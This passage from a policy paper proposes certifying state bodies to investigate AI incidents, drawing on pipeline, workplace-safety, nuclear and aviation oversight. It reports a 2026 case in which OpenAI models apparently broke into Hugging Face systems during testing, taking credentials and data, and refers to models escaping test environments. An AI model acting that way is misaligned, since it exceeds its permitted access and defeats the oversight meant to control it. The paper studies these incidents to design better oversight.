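A state that doesn't certify can sign an agreement under section 60106. The state then inspects pipelines and checks records, but reports violations to federal officials, who decide on enforcement. The Office of Pipeline Safety, the PHMSA office that runs the programme, has described this as an option for state agencies that don't meet the criteria for certification.

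Under this arrangement, a state inspector could report problems that nobody acts on. Since 2002, the law has therefore given the Secretary 60 days to take enforcement action or explain in writing why not. An AI statute should copy this rule, because a state office that found a serious fault in a developer's safeguards might otherwise get no reply.

Nearly every state has a certified agency for natural gas pipelines. PHMSA's *Appendix F* (2022) lists 51 certified agencies, including those of the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico and two in Arkansas. For underground gas storage, a separate PHMSA list for 2022 has ten certified agencies and four under agreements. PHMSA's *Appendix F* (2024) has seven of each, because Kansas, Michigan and Mississippi had moved from certification to agreements. The lists don't include the reasons, but they show that a state can give up certification and keep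 working under an agreement, which is better than having to choose between full authority and none.

The rule for pipelines that cross state lines is different, and it matters more for AI. Even a certified state can't enforce federal safety standards on an interstate pipeline, but it can sign a further agreement to help oversee one. Under the U.S. Code, that agreement must include a plan for the state to take part in special investigations of incidents or new construction, and it may let the state take on additional investigative duties. The Secretary must first find in writing, among other things, that the extra work won't harm the state's oversight of its own pipelines.

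States have made little use of these arrangements. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Interstate Pipeline Inspections* (2018) that nine states had agreements allowing them to take part in every kind of interstate inspection activity.

A frontier model is much more like an interstate pipeline than a local one, because its developer may train it in one state and run it in several others for users everywhere. If Congress copied section 60105 and limited it to incidents within a single state, states would have almost nothing to investigate. The interstate agreements are a better starting point because they can give a state investigative work while federal officials keep enforcement. Under a similar agreement for AI, a state body could establish the cause of an incident and leave any federal penalty to federal officials.

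### Who pays for the state's work

Section 60107 lets the federal government pay up to 80% of the reasonable cost of a state's pipeline programme, and the state must ensure it will cover the rest unless the Secretary waives this requirement. The actual federal share is usually lower. PHMSA's *State Pipeline Safety Program Base and Underground Natural Gas Storage Grant Awards* (2025) shows $82.0 million in grants towards $145.6 million in estimated costs for gas and hazardous-liquid pipelines, or about 56%. Individual gas programmes received between 44% and 58%. The much smaller underground storage programme received the full 80%, or $4.0 million.

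Under *Title 49* of the Code of Federal Regulations, PHMSA has also put increasing weight on state performance since 1993 when allocating the grants. The Office of Pipeline Safety's archived page *State Programs* lists the number and qualifications of a state's inspectors among the factors in the formula. A poorly staffed state may therefore get less money, even though it may have the greatest need to hire.

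These terms could still change. A House committee approved a pipeline safety bill in July 2026, ahead of negotiations with the Senate on a final version (Picon, 2026, *Committee approves bipartisan pipeline safety bill*).

The main funding problem for AI is that an investigator may have long periods without a case, and copying the grant formula wouldn't solve it. Routine inspection keeps pipeline inspectors employed and familiar with the equipment between incidents. Federal grants supported about 51,747 days of state inspections in 2021 but only 2,132 days of incident investigation, according to OMB, the White House budget office. A state AI office with no duties between incidents would struggle to justify its budget and might lose its best staff, so it would make sense to give it related work such as reviewing near misses.

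### Workplace safety: "at least as effective"

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, uses a more gradual procedure. Under section 18 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a state that wants to take over setting and enforcing workplace safety standards submits a plan. The state's standards and enforcement must be ones that are or will be "at least as effective" as the federal ones in keeping workers safe, though they don't have to match them.

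The plan must name a responsible state agency and give its inspectors a right to enter workplaces that is at least as effective as the federal right. The state must give satisfactory assurances that the agency has, or will have, the necessary legal authority and qualified staff, and that the state will fund the programme adequately. Employers must keep reporting to the Secretary of Labor as if the state plan didn't exist, so the federal government still gets information directly after it hands over the work.

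A state can get initial approval by promising to meet the requirements later, so that approval doesn't end federal authority. The state then passes the laws, hires the staff and writes the procedures in its plan, normally within three years, and OSHA certifies that it has done so. In the meantime, OSHA may agree to hold back its own enforcement where the state programme is working. Final approval depends on how the programme has operated in practice, and can come no sooner than three years after initial approval. Federal enforcement authority over the matters that the plan covers lapses only after final approval.

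In 2025, 21 states and Puerto Rico had plans covering private employers. Six more states and the US Virgin Islands had plans only for state and local government workers. The federal government pays up to half the cost of running an approved plan.

Comparing a state programme with the federal one is unreliable because the federal programme may itself be understaffed. In *AFL-CIO v. Marshall* (1978), a federal appeals court held that matching federal staffing levels could serve only as a temporary test, and that the Labor Department had to work out how many inspectors a fully effective state programme needed. An AI law would have the same problem from the start. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary can't open an investigation, so a state office could be "at least as effective" without investigating any incidents.

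### Nuclear materials: adequate and compatible

Since 1959, section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act has let states take over regulating many radioactive materials, including those used in hospitals and industry. The governor certifies that the state has an adequate programme for controlling radiation hazards and wants the responsibility. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must then find for itself that the programme is adequate to protect public health and safety and compatible with the federal one. It publishes the proposed agreement for comment before signing.

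The two findings are separate because a state could protect its own residents well, and so be adequate, while using definitions or labels that cause confusion when a radioactive source crosses the border. The NRC therefore sorts its rules by how closely a state must follow them. A state's basic radiation protection standards, and its rules with significant effects across state lines, must be essentially identical to the NRC's. For some other rules, a state only has to meet the same objective, and it can leave others out.

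An AI regulator could sort its requirements the same way, which would help avoid the mismatched state reports that CSET found in healthcare. It could set one definition of an incident and one format for event timelines, but let each certified body organise its own office.

At the start of 2025, 39 states had these agreements. The NRC offers training, but states generally pay for their own programmes, often through fees on licence holders. Section 274 also lets a state carry out inspections for the NRC on a cooperative basis without taking over regulation.

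The table compares what the three programmes look for in a state.

| | Pipelines | Workplace safety | Nuclear materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Jurisdiction, with penalties and injunctions much like the federal ones | A named agency with effective rights of entry and enforcement | State law allowing it to license, inspect and enforce |
| Staff | Enough inspectors who meet federal qualifications | Enough qualified staff for a fully effective programme | Staff with scientific education and radiation training |
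| Money | Up to 80% federal; about 56% in 2025 for the main programmes | Up to 50% federal | Mostly state money, often from licence fees |
| Standards | Federal minimum; stricter compatible rules allowed within the state | At least as effective as the federal standards | Adequate and compatible |
| Records | Yearly report on inspections, accidents and their causes | Employers and the state both report to Washington | State and NRC exchange information on significant events |

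### What legal scholars propose for AI

Legal scholars have suggested similar partnerships for AI, but their proposals mostly treat incidents as something to report, if they mention them at all. Rubenstein suggests that Congress could fund state AI safety testing, pay states that adopt federal risk-management standards, or let state attorneys general investigate and prosecute breaches of a federal AI law. The last idea resembles the FRONTIER Act's opt-in, and it concerns enforcement rather than finding technical causes. Rubenstein thinks a large programme is unlikely soon but considers small, targeted ones feasible. Certifying a few incident investigators would be a programme of about that size.

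Rubenstein also explains that conditions on federal grants must be clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting, must relate to the purpose of the programme, and can't be so severe that the state has no real choice. Congress should therefore write the certification criteria into the law or have the regulator publish them before states apply. It also shouldn't threaten a state's unrelated funding to make it set up an AI office.

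*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) uses the Clean Air Act as a model. Federal law would set minimum standards, and states could add to them or get waivers to try something else. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency that houses CAISI, could coordinate the technical side. Hung focuses mostly on rules for issues such as discrimination and explainability, where harms differ from place to place. That reasoning is less persuasive for a model that escapes its test environment, since the cause is likely to be the same wherever the damage occurs.

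Two other proposals mention incidents. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) argues that Congress should preempt state AI laws gradually, and only where it has adopted a federal policy of its own. The paper's suggested policies include mandatory incident reporting and a stronger federal response to incidents, but not certified state investigators. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) also treats incident reporting as a natural subject for federal law. It notes that Congress let states enforce federal food-labelling rules but not change them. Certification would need a similar division of work.

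Fu and Phillips-Robins also give the best argument against delegating at all. They say some fields, such as the NRC's, need so much technical skill that it is more effective to gather the experts in one place. The NRC's record supports both sides. It has handed oversight of thousands of routine users of radioactive materials to the states, but the law keeps nuclear reactors under federal control. Frontier models are probably more like reactors, since few people understand them well. A sensible AI programme would therefore certify perhaps three or four strong state bodies instead of encouraging all fifty states to compete for the same engineers. The other states could send staff to help or leave the work to the central regulator.

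### Draft criteria for an AI incident investigator

The table below is a first attempt at criteria for a state body that would lead safety investigations. "Borrowed" means that one of the three programmes, or another arrangement described earlier, has something similar.

| Criterion | What the applicant would have to show | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible body | A state law naming one office to lead investigations | Borrowed from workplace safety |
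| Access to evidence | Legal power to obtain records and interviews, including from developers based in other states | Borrowed from pipelines and workplace safety; the out-of-state reach is new |
| Staff | Enough qualified investigators for the expected number and difficulty of cases | Borrowed from pipelines; the formula is new |
| Steady funding | A budget that doesn't depend on how many incidents occur | New |
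| Common definitions | The same incident definitions and report formats as other certified bodies | Borrowed from nuclear materials |
| Reporting of causes | A yearly summary of each investigation and its findings | Borrowed from pipelines |
| Independence | No financial ties to developers, and no part in approving the model under investigation | Borrowed in part from the FRONTIER Act's rules for private auditors |
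| Protected interviews | A rule keeping safety interviews away from officials who seek penalties | New |
| Secure storage | A tested system for holding sensitive logs and, where necessary, model weights | New |
| Shared evidence | A standing right for the central regulator to see the file | New in this form |
| Demonstrated skill | A correct account of the cause of a staged incident | New |

An applicant should be able to meet some criteria after it is certified. A state with too few investigators, for example, could start with smaller cases while it hires. But a state that can't securely store evidence about stolen models shouldn't receive that evidence. The state also needs legal authority to obtain evidence before it is certified, because a legislature can't easily pass a new law in the week after an incident.

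Protected interviews would be a departure from the three programmes, in which the state agency that inspects usually also enforces. Combining those roles suits routine inspection, where an inspector can often see the violation, but it suits an AI safety investigation less well because explaining an incident may depend on what engineers are willing to say.

The last criterion would probably be the most useful and the most disputed. The central regulator would give the applicant logs, internal messages and training records from a staged incident, and a few weeks to explain what happened. The exercise should have a tempting wrong answer, as the Hugging Face attack did when OpenAI took it mainly for a security problem. The test could check whether investigators stop at the security flaw or also ask why the model tried to exploit it.

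Staged investigation exercises would be expensive to build, and the regulator couldn't reuse one for long because applicants would share the details. They would also test applicants on problems with known answers, while real incidents may have several causes, or one that nobody can establish with confidence. Still, an office that can't solve a staged case is unlikely to do better on a real one.

### Checking the law or checking the skill

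Critics could reasonably object that certification mostly checks paperwork, because under the pipeline statute a state declares that it meets the criteria. PHMSA's *2137-0584 2025 Supporting Statement* (2025) estimates that each of the 66 gas and hazardous-liquid programmes needs about 58.5 hours to prepare its yearly submission. That is about a week and a half of one person's time, enough to assemble records but not to prove that the programme's staff can investigate an explosion.

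Certification alone is weak evidence of how much an agency can do, as state gas storage programmes show. Montana's commission was certified in 2024, with an estimated storage budget of $16,943 for the following year. California's storage agency worked under the lesser agreement in 2024, despite an estimated budget of more than $2.8 million. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a state with little gas storage needs little money, and Montana's commission also runs a gas pipeline programme whose staff may do both jobs.

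The paperwork is still useful because an office without legal authority or money will fail however clever its staff are, and both are easy to check in advance. Congress also seems to have accepted that law alone wasn't enough when it added the two declarations about capacity in 2020. Later reviews of a body's work can reveal more, but they come too late to help with its first AI case, which could be very serious.

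A provisional certificate would work better. The pipeline law lets the Secretary approve state inspectors' qualifications conditionally until they complete further requirements, and whole workplace safety programmes go through a trial period. An AI investigation body could begin by working under federal investigators or another state's certified team. It would then lead an investigation of a less serious incident with a federal investigator present, and receive a full certificate only after doing that well.

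OSHA can judge a state by its actual operations because workplace inspections and accidents happen regularly. AI incidents serious enough to investigate may be too rare in any one state for this to work. A provisional body would therefore need to join investigations elsewhere and practise on staged incidents and near misses, and the central regulator would have to count that experience towards certification.

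Provisional status can also last too long. California's workplace safety plan received initial approval in 1973 and still didn't have final approval in 2025, although the state runs one of the country's largest programmes. To avoid this, an AI certificate could expire after, say, three years unless the regulator grants full status or gives written reasons for an extension. The regulator would need a deadline too, because a state shouldn't lose its certificate just because federal staff didn't have time to observe its investigators.

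## How certified bodies are evaluated

An office that was qualified when certified can be unfit three years later, because investigators leave, backlogs grow and procedures go out of date. A central regulator needs to notice the decline before a serious incident exposes it. The NRC has a detailed system for this, which includes a separate rating for how each state handles incidents.

### Who reviews a state programme

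The NRC's *Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program (IMPEP)* (2019), a management directive, sets the rules for IMPEP reviews. The NRC's *Implementation of the Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program (IMPEP)* (2020) requires a review team of at least three: a leader from the NRC, an NRC officer who works with the states, and someone from another state's programme. The same person shouldn't lead two consecutive reviews of a programme. A team of at least eight, half of them from the states, reviews the NRC's own materials programme under the same process.

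Reviewers from other states do the same job themselves, and a struggling office may find them easier to talk to. They also know that their own programmes will be reviewed in turn, which could make them lenient. This risk would be greater in an AI scheme with only three or four certified bodies, since the same few people would keep reviewing one another.

The team leader sends the state a questionnaire at least 120 days before the visit. Reviewers accompany some of the state's inspectors on real inspections, then usually spend a week at the office reading files and interviewing staff. The state can correct factual errors in the draft report before a board considers it.

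Until 2026, reviews normally took place every four years, or every five for a programme with two clean reviews in a row. New programmes get their first review about 18 months after their agreement takes effect. Connecticut, the 40th state with an NRC agreement, is due for its first review in March 2027.

### What counts as good incident work

Five indicators apply to every programme: staffing and training, inspection timeliness, inspection quality, licensing quality, and the quality of work on incidents and allegations. Another covers state law and regulations, and three more cover specialised work that only some states do.

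For incidents, reviewers follow the NRC's *Reviewing the Common Performance Indicator, Technical Quality of Incident and Allegation Activities* (2020). They begin with a national database of events involving nuclear materials. If the state had fewer than ten reportable events since the last review, they read the file on every one; otherwise they read a cross-section. They also look at a few events that the state decided were not reportable. This helps prevent a state from improving its record by classifying awkward cases as minor.

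The reviewers check whether the state responded quickly enough for the risk, whether it visited the site when it should have, and whether it resolved differences between its findings and the company's account. They also check that the company's fixes match the root cause. If equipment failed, the state should have passed the make, model and serial number to the regulator responsible for that device, in case the design is faulty. An AI programme would need an equivalent requirement, so that a body investigating one developer's failed safeguard warns other developers that may depend on the same safeguard.

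The procedure does not require reviewers to determine the cause themselves, so they can confirm that an investigation was prompt, well staffed and properly recorded without noticing that its conclusion was wrong. This may not matter much when a radioactive source leaks, since the cause is often easy to establish, but it would matter a great deal if a model escaped its test environment.

### Ratings and the board that decides

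The team proposes one of three ratings for each indicator: satisfactory, satisfactory but needs improvement, or unsatisfactory. Some of the NRC's thresholds are numerical. For example, reviewers should consider an unsatisfactory rating if more than 25% of a state's high-priority inspections are overdue. Most are verbal, and the middle rating often applies when a fault appears in "more than a few, but less than most" of the cases, which is workable when reviewers have forty cases but nearly meaningless when they have only four.

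A Management Review Board then considers the report. It consists of four senior NRC managers, one of them from a region other than the state's own, and a representative of the states. The chair makes the final decision on each rating and on whether the programme as a whole is adequate, adequate but needs improvement, or not adequate. A state that objects to being placed under closer oversight has seven days to appeal to the NRC's executive director. The stronger sanctions need the commission's approval.

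The chair can find a programme "not adequate" only after giving it more than one unsatisfactory rating and concluding that it can't reasonably ensure public health and safety. The NRC has a practical reason to keep this bar high, since it might have to take over the state's work.

### Recent results

The NRC's *Annual Report on the National Materials Program Performance for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) covers 40 programmes, 39 run by states and one by the NRC. It lists 36 as adequate and four, in Arkansas, Mississippi, New York and Washington, as adequate but in need of improvement. No programme was found inadequate in any year from 2019 to 2024.

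Of the 312 indicator ratings reviewers gave in the five years before fiscal 2024, 279 were satisfactory, 22 were in the middle category and 11 were unsatisfactory. States struggled most with adopting new federal regulations on time. The totals alone don't show whether most of these programmes are good or the reviews are lenient.

Washington's case suggests that the reviews find real faults. In 2022, reviewers rated its incident and allegation work unsatisfactory. The NRC's *Washington FY2024 Final Follow-Up IMPEP Report* recounts that they told the state to document its response to a 2019 contamination incident at the University of Washington. The missing information included why officials had cleared a home, a restaurant and a state vehicle, and what doses two contaminated inspectors had received. The state also had to locate its allegation records and check whether it had closed those cases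 properly.

A team from the NRC and three other states returned in April 2024. By then Washington had dealt with the recommendation on the 2019 incident, but it had not fully implemented its new incident procedures, and the rating stayed unsatisfactory. The rating for its inspection schedule had also fallen, from satisfactory in 2022 to unsatisfactory. Turnover explains part of this. The radioactive materials section, which had 11 posts, lost four people in two years and went almost a year without a manager. By July 2025 the NRC had seen enough improvement to reduce its oversight calls from monthly to every two months.

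The review found a badly documented incident, but about three years after it happened, and the office's problems still weren't fixed two years later. An AI regulator working at that speed might find that the developer had deleted the logs and retired the model.

Washington's two unsatisfactory ratings also made the NRC miss a target it reports to Congress, which allows each programme no more than one such rating. The agency has since replaced that target with one that allows no more than 20% of programmes to be under closer oversight, and says the change was unrelated to any particular state. With four of 40 programmes under closer oversight, the NRC would easily meet the new target, however badly one of them was doing. A percentage target would make even less sense for a handful of AI investigators.

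### Longer gaps between reviews

In February 2026, the NRC extended the normal interval between reviews from four years to five, and to six for consistently strong programmes. The NRC's *Implementation of Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program and Management Review Board Efficiencies* explains the changes mainly as a way to save money and staff time. Reviewers now do more of the work remotely. The board no longer meets when every rating is satisfactory, and its remaining meetings are closed to the public, a change states had wanted so that they could speak more freely.

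Under its *Performance-Based Extension to Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program Review Cycles*, the NRC plans six to eight reviews a year until 2030, compared with 12, including follow-ups, in fiscal 2024. Gaps between reviews could already be long. Virginia had a review in fiscal 2020, and the NRC's *Virginia Final IMPEP Report* says the next board decision, again favourable, came in January 2026.

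Texas is one of the strong programmes. According to the NRC's *Texas Draft IMPEP Report* (2026), reviewers read 41 inspection reports, accompanied seven inspectors and proposed a satisfactory rating on every indicator, with the next review in about six years. Yet 23 people left the state's radiation section, which has about 35 technical posts, during the four years under review. If people keep leaving at that rate, many of those whose work earned the rating will be gone before the next review. A meeting planned for the halfway point should help, though it is a weaker check than reading files.

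Six years between reviews would be far too long for AI, because the models and the methods for examining them would change several times. Reviews would be better tied to events, such as the loss of a lead investigator or the end of a serious case, with a yearly check as a minimum. The NRC can already order a special review when a state loses key staff or funding. Closed board meetings are easier to defend, since the files might contain security details, as long as the regulator publishes the ratings and its reasons.

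### Annual reports and annual scores

Workplace safety and pipeline regulators check states more often. OSHA publishes a monitoring report on each state plan every year, with a fuller review of case files in alternate years. Its measures include how quickly a state responds to a worker's death. Response time is useful and easy to measure, but a state that responds quickly can still investigate poorly.

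In 2009, after a series of deaths on Las Vegas construction sites, OSHA reviewed Nevada's files on fatal accidents and found serious weaknesses. It then ordered special reviews of the other state plans. Two years later, the Labor Department's inspector general reported that OSHA still hadn't determined whether state plans met the "at least as effective" test. OSHA had plenty of data on what states did, such as the number of inspections, but much less on whether workplaces were safer as a result.

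The pipeline regulator, PHMSA, evaluates each state every year and turns the results into a score that affects the state's grant. The factors include the quality of the state's inspections, investigations and records. A score makes it easy to compare states and gives them a financial reason to improve. But good records can make up for weak technical work unless the regulator sets a separate minimum for each.

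### San Bruno

On September 9, 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas pipeline ruptured in a residential part of San Bruno, near San Francisco, and the gas ignited. Eight people died, the fire destroyed 38 homes, and PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas. Because the pipeline lay entirely within California, the California Public Utilities Commission, a certified body, was responsible for overseeing its safety.

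In its 2011 accident report, the NTSB traced the rupture to a section of pipe that PG&E had installed in 1956. One of its lengthwise seams was only partly welded. The defect was visible, but nobody rejected the pipe, and a crack grew from it over the following decades. On the day of the accident, poorly planned electrical work at a gas terminal raised the pressure, and the seam gave way.

PG&E's records described the pipe as seamless. The company used such records to decide what could go wrong with each section and how to inspect it, so it had chosen a method that detects external corrosion but not bad welds. A pressure test would probably have exposed the defect, but both California and the federal government had exempted existing pipelines when they introduced testing requirements.

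The California commission had audited PG&E's programme for managing these risks without detecting how inadequate it was. The NTSB named this failure as a contributing cause of the accident. It also criticised PHMSA, the body above the commission, for weak monitoring of state programmes and for lacking meaningful measures of how well they worked.

PHMSA was evaluating states regularly at the time, but confirming that California had audited PG&E would not have shown whether the audit was any good. To find that out, an evaluator would have had to pick a stretch of pipe and ask how anyone knew it was seamless. That question might have exposed the error, since the NTSB found no evidence that American manufacturers made seamless pipe that wide in the 1950s.

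In 2011, California ordered operators to test or replace pipelines that had never had a proper pressure test, and Congress soon required operators to verify the records behind their pressure limits. The NTSB also asked for an audit of the certification programme, which the Transportation Department's inspector general published in 2014. The audit, *PHMSA's State Pipeline Safety Program Lacks Effective Management and Oversight*, found that PHMSA's guidance and procedures didn't ensure that state inspections covered all the federal requirements. Congress didn't require states to declare that they had enough inspectors until 2020, ten years after the explosion.

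AI investigators could repeat the mistake by relying on a developer's summary of a training run. If the summary wrongly says that the company never rewarded a certain behaviour, and the certified body copies that into its findings, an evaluator who reads only the body's file will miss the error. Each evaluation should therefore trace a few of the developer's important claims back to the raw logs.

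### Too few cases to judge

Even a careful review can mislead if it covers only a few files. If a state body mishandles 20% of its investigations, and its mistakes are independent, a review of four files has a 0.8^4, or about 41%, chance of finding nothing wrong. With 20 files, the chance falls to about 1%.

The table gives the chance that a review finds no mishandled cases. It also shows how that chance changes if reviewers notice only half of the mishandled cases, which may be realistic for technical work, and the chance for a good body that mishandles 5% of its cases.

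| Files reviewed | Poor body (20% mishandled) | Poor body, half the errors noticed | Good body (5% mishandled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 66% | 81% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 60% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% | 36% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 7% | 28% |

Nuclear regulators do enough routine work to avoid the worst of this problem. The NRC's *Reviewing the Common Performance Indicator, Technical Quality of Licensing Actions* (2020) suggests a sample of roughly 10 to 25 licensing decisions. If a fifth of Texas's inspections had been poor, the Texas team's 41 inspection reports would almost certainly have included some of them.

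A larger sample also lets the regulator allow for an occasional mistake. If it accepts up to two bad files out of 20 and notices every error, it will pass about 92% of good bodies and 21% of poor ones. No rule separates them as well with four files. Failing a body for a single bad file would pass 81% of good bodies and 41% of poor ones.

NRC reviewers rightly read every incident file when there are fewer than ten. This shows how the office handled those cases, but the regulator needs to know how it will handle the next one, and so few files are weak evidence of that. If a body mishandled a fifth of its cases, reviewers would need 14 files before the chance of a clean record fell below 5%. At two serious AI incidents a year, that would take seven years. The evidence is probably even weaker than this calculation suggests, because mistakes aren't independent. If the only senior investigator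 always overlooks training data, every file will have the same gap.

### Simulated incidents

A regulator that can't wait for enough real incidents can test certified bodies on staged ones. Staged cases could serve as an entry test and would be just as useful for yearly evaluations afterward. The regulator can give several bodies the same case and compare their work, and can include rare, severe kinds of incident that a state may never have seen.

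A regulator could test an AI incident investigator by training a small model to misbehave for a known reason, running it in a sealed test environment and handing over the logs from the run. Pipeline investigators can't be tested in the same way, because no regulator would cause a real explosion for a test. The regulator should grade the evidence for the conclusion as well as the conclusion itself, since an investigator could guess the right cause.

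Two exercises a year would add six cases over three years to the four real ones. With ten cases instead of four, the chance of a poor body appearing to have made no mistakes would fall from 41% to 11%. This assumes people perform equally well in exercises and real cases, which they probably don't. An office may assign its best people to a test, and no company lawyer delays the release of documents in an exercise. A small model used in an exercise is also easier to understand than a frontier model.

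Surprise would make the exercises more realistic. The regulator could submit a staged report through the normal channel and reveal that it was staged once the office had decided how to respond. It should not run a full exercise unannounced, because that could keep investigators away from a real emergency.

### Repeating a finished investigation

The central regulator could also give the evidence from a closed case to a second team without showing it the original conclusion. This addresses the weakness that San Bruno exposed, because the second team must redo the analysis rather than just confirm that it was done. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, a second team could have used the raw logs to check OpenAI's revised account of the cause.

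Repeat analysis works better if the developer has preserved the model as it was at the time of the incident, so that the second team can run it again under the same conditions. Investigators of a pipeline explosion can't do this because they have only the wreckage. The second team should also be able to request new evidence, since the first may never have asked for an important set of messages. Repeat analysis is expensive and requires the central regulator to keep its own skilled investigators, so the regulator could probably afford to repeat only one case per body every year or two.

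If the two teams disagree, either could be wrong. Before marking the certified body down, the regulator should ask both teams what evidence would change their minds, particularly if the regulator's own earlier decisions are relevant to the incident.

### Watching a live case

Files don't record the questions that nobody asked, which is a good reason to send observers. The NRC's procedure lets reviewers watch a state handle a new incident if one occurs during their visit and the state's managers agree. But if a state has two serious incidents a year, the chance of one starting in any given week is only about 4%.

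An AI statute could instead let the central regulator attach an observer whenever a certified body opens a serious case. The observer could come from another certified body, which would spread experience among offices that each see few incidents. The observer would watch how the team chose its evidence, dealt with a developer's refusals and tested rival explanations, then write an assessment after the case closed.

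People work more carefully when someone is watching, so observation shows roughly the best an office can do. An experienced observer will also be tempted to help. In a dangerous case they should, because finding the cause matters more than testing the office unaided, but the regulator then shouldn't count the result as proof that the office can investigate alone.

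## Which cases the central regulator leaves to certified bodies

A regulator may know which state offices can investigate but not which one should take a case when two want it or none does. Rules on deference should settle this before an incident. Otherwise, the developer's systems may delete old logs while the offices argue.

### What a deference rule has to settle

One office has to lead each investigation. It orders the developer to preserve evidence, chooses whom to interview and writes the account of what happened. Other offices can help, but the developer should have a single office to deal with.

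The rule must also specify who is told about each case. The central regulator should receive every incident report, including those on cases it leaves to others, much as employers in states with their own workplace safety plans still report to the Secretary of Labor. Certified bodies also need information from the central regulator. If Illinois is examining a failed safeguard and federal investigators have just seen the same failure at another company, they should tell Illinois within days.

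The central regulator may want to join a case it doesn't lead. A law could let it join whenever it likes, only by invitation, or when a listed event occurs, such as a second incident of the same kind. The first option is simplest, but a state has little reason to build a strong team if it expects federal staff to arrive for every interesting case. A list of events is probably better, as long as the central regulator can still send an observer.

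Finally, the rule has to specify how much weight the central regulator gives a certified body's finding. The regulator could adopt the finding as its own, presume it correct until someone shows an error, or treat it as one piece of evidence among others. A timeline based on logs that everyone can read should stand unless new evidence appears. An explanation of why training produced a behaviour is easier to get wrong, and other developers may redesign their safeguards around it, so the regulator should review it before accepting it.

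Any rule for assigning cases has to work with what people know on the first day. It can't depend on the cause of an incident, because the office assigned to the case won't have investigated the cause yet.

### Two federal precedents

Section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act lets states take over, by agreement, regulating many radioactive materials. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps authority over nuclear reactors, imports and exports, and disposal at sea. States can regulate the materials that fuel reactors and bombs only in quantities too small to sustain a chain reaction. The Commission also keeps its authority to protect defence and security.

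These lines work because everyone can see them before anything goes wrong, and an accident doesn't change which side a facility is on. A hospital with a radiation source, for example, stays in a different category from a power station.

A computing threshold would reserve too many AI incidents for the central regulator. If cases above the FRONTIER Act's threshold were treated the way reactors are in nuclear regulation, every incident under the bill would be reserved and the states would have none to investigate. To delegate any, Congress would have to divide frontier incidents by some other criterion, and none is as clear as critical mass.

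In U.S. aviation, the NTSB can delegate fact-finding but not the determination of probable cause. Under section 1131 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, it can ask the Secretary of Transportation to investigate an accident and report the facts, and it must then use that report in its determination. The board's rules include a standing request that covers most small-aircraft accidents in which nobody on board died, but not airline accidents or midair collisions. FAA staff do the fieldwork but can't hold public hearings, and the board can take over any of these cases.

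The statute bars the NTSB from handing over an accident if someone alleges that the federal government caused it by acting wrongly or failing to act. Without this exception, the FAA would sometimes investigate itself, because it certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control. An AI law should copy the exception. If the AI regulator approved the developer's safety plan, an outside panel or a certified body that had no part in the approval should determine the cause.

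When one office does the fieldwork and another determines the cause, the second has to rely on the questions the first asked. The San Bruno explosion showed how long an error in a record can go uncorrected when people rely on the file. The arrangement suits light aircraft accidents because investigators have seen thousands of similar ones and know what to collect. Nobody has that experience with models that escape their test environments, so the two offices would have to work together on those cases from the start.

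### Who learned of the Hugging Face attack, and when

In its technical report, OpenAI dates its models' break-in at Hugging Face to July 11–13, 2026.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed it to an autonomous AI agent and said the company didn't yet know which model was responsible. The attacker had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models. It had already reported the attack to the FBI, according to the letter that the Iowa Attorney General and fourteen others sent in August.

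OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer checking on its own data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to suspect their own models the next day, and they told Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the incident publicly on July 21, calling it unprecedented and saying that its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). The claim of internal discovery is accurate, but the announcement leaves out that the alert came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

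OpenAI notified the EU, but a California official told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the company didn't have to notify the state, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

State attorneys general acted under their states' general laws. On August 24 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer-protection laws. Neither California nor New York signed the August letter, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and later issued a subpoena, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On November 16 Bonta sued, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the attack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

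In September, Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and said it was reckless to have continued testing after staff detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). The European Commission first used its AI Act enforcement powers in August, when it asked leading developers about their security practices, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By October it had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic by name (dpa-AFX, 2026, *KI-Angriffe*).

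Alabama's subpoena came weeks before California's, although OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. No rule gave either state priority.

### Dividing by severity

The central regulator could leave minor incidents to certified bodies and reserve serious ones for itself, which is roughly how the NTSB's standing request works. This division may be harder to apply to AI because the severity of an AI incident can take much longer to judge than that of a plane crash, which is usually clear within hours.

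Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the attack against the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Only the deception category could apply, because the other three require actual harm. Arnold and Llerena found every part of that category arguable, and they point out that officials often can't settle such questions without the information a report is supposed to provide. A rule that used the same test to decide which cases go to certified bodies would have the same problem, because someone would have to investigate a case before the regulator could assign it.

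Severity can also mean either the damage an incident does or the danger it reveals. The attack did little damage, which would put a certified body in charge, but what the models had shown they could do was serious enough for the centre to lead. Severity should be measured by the danger revealed, even though officials will sometimes disagree about it. Damage is easier to measure, but relying on it would send a case to the less experienced office whenever a dangerous model happened to hurt nobody.

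### Dividing by place

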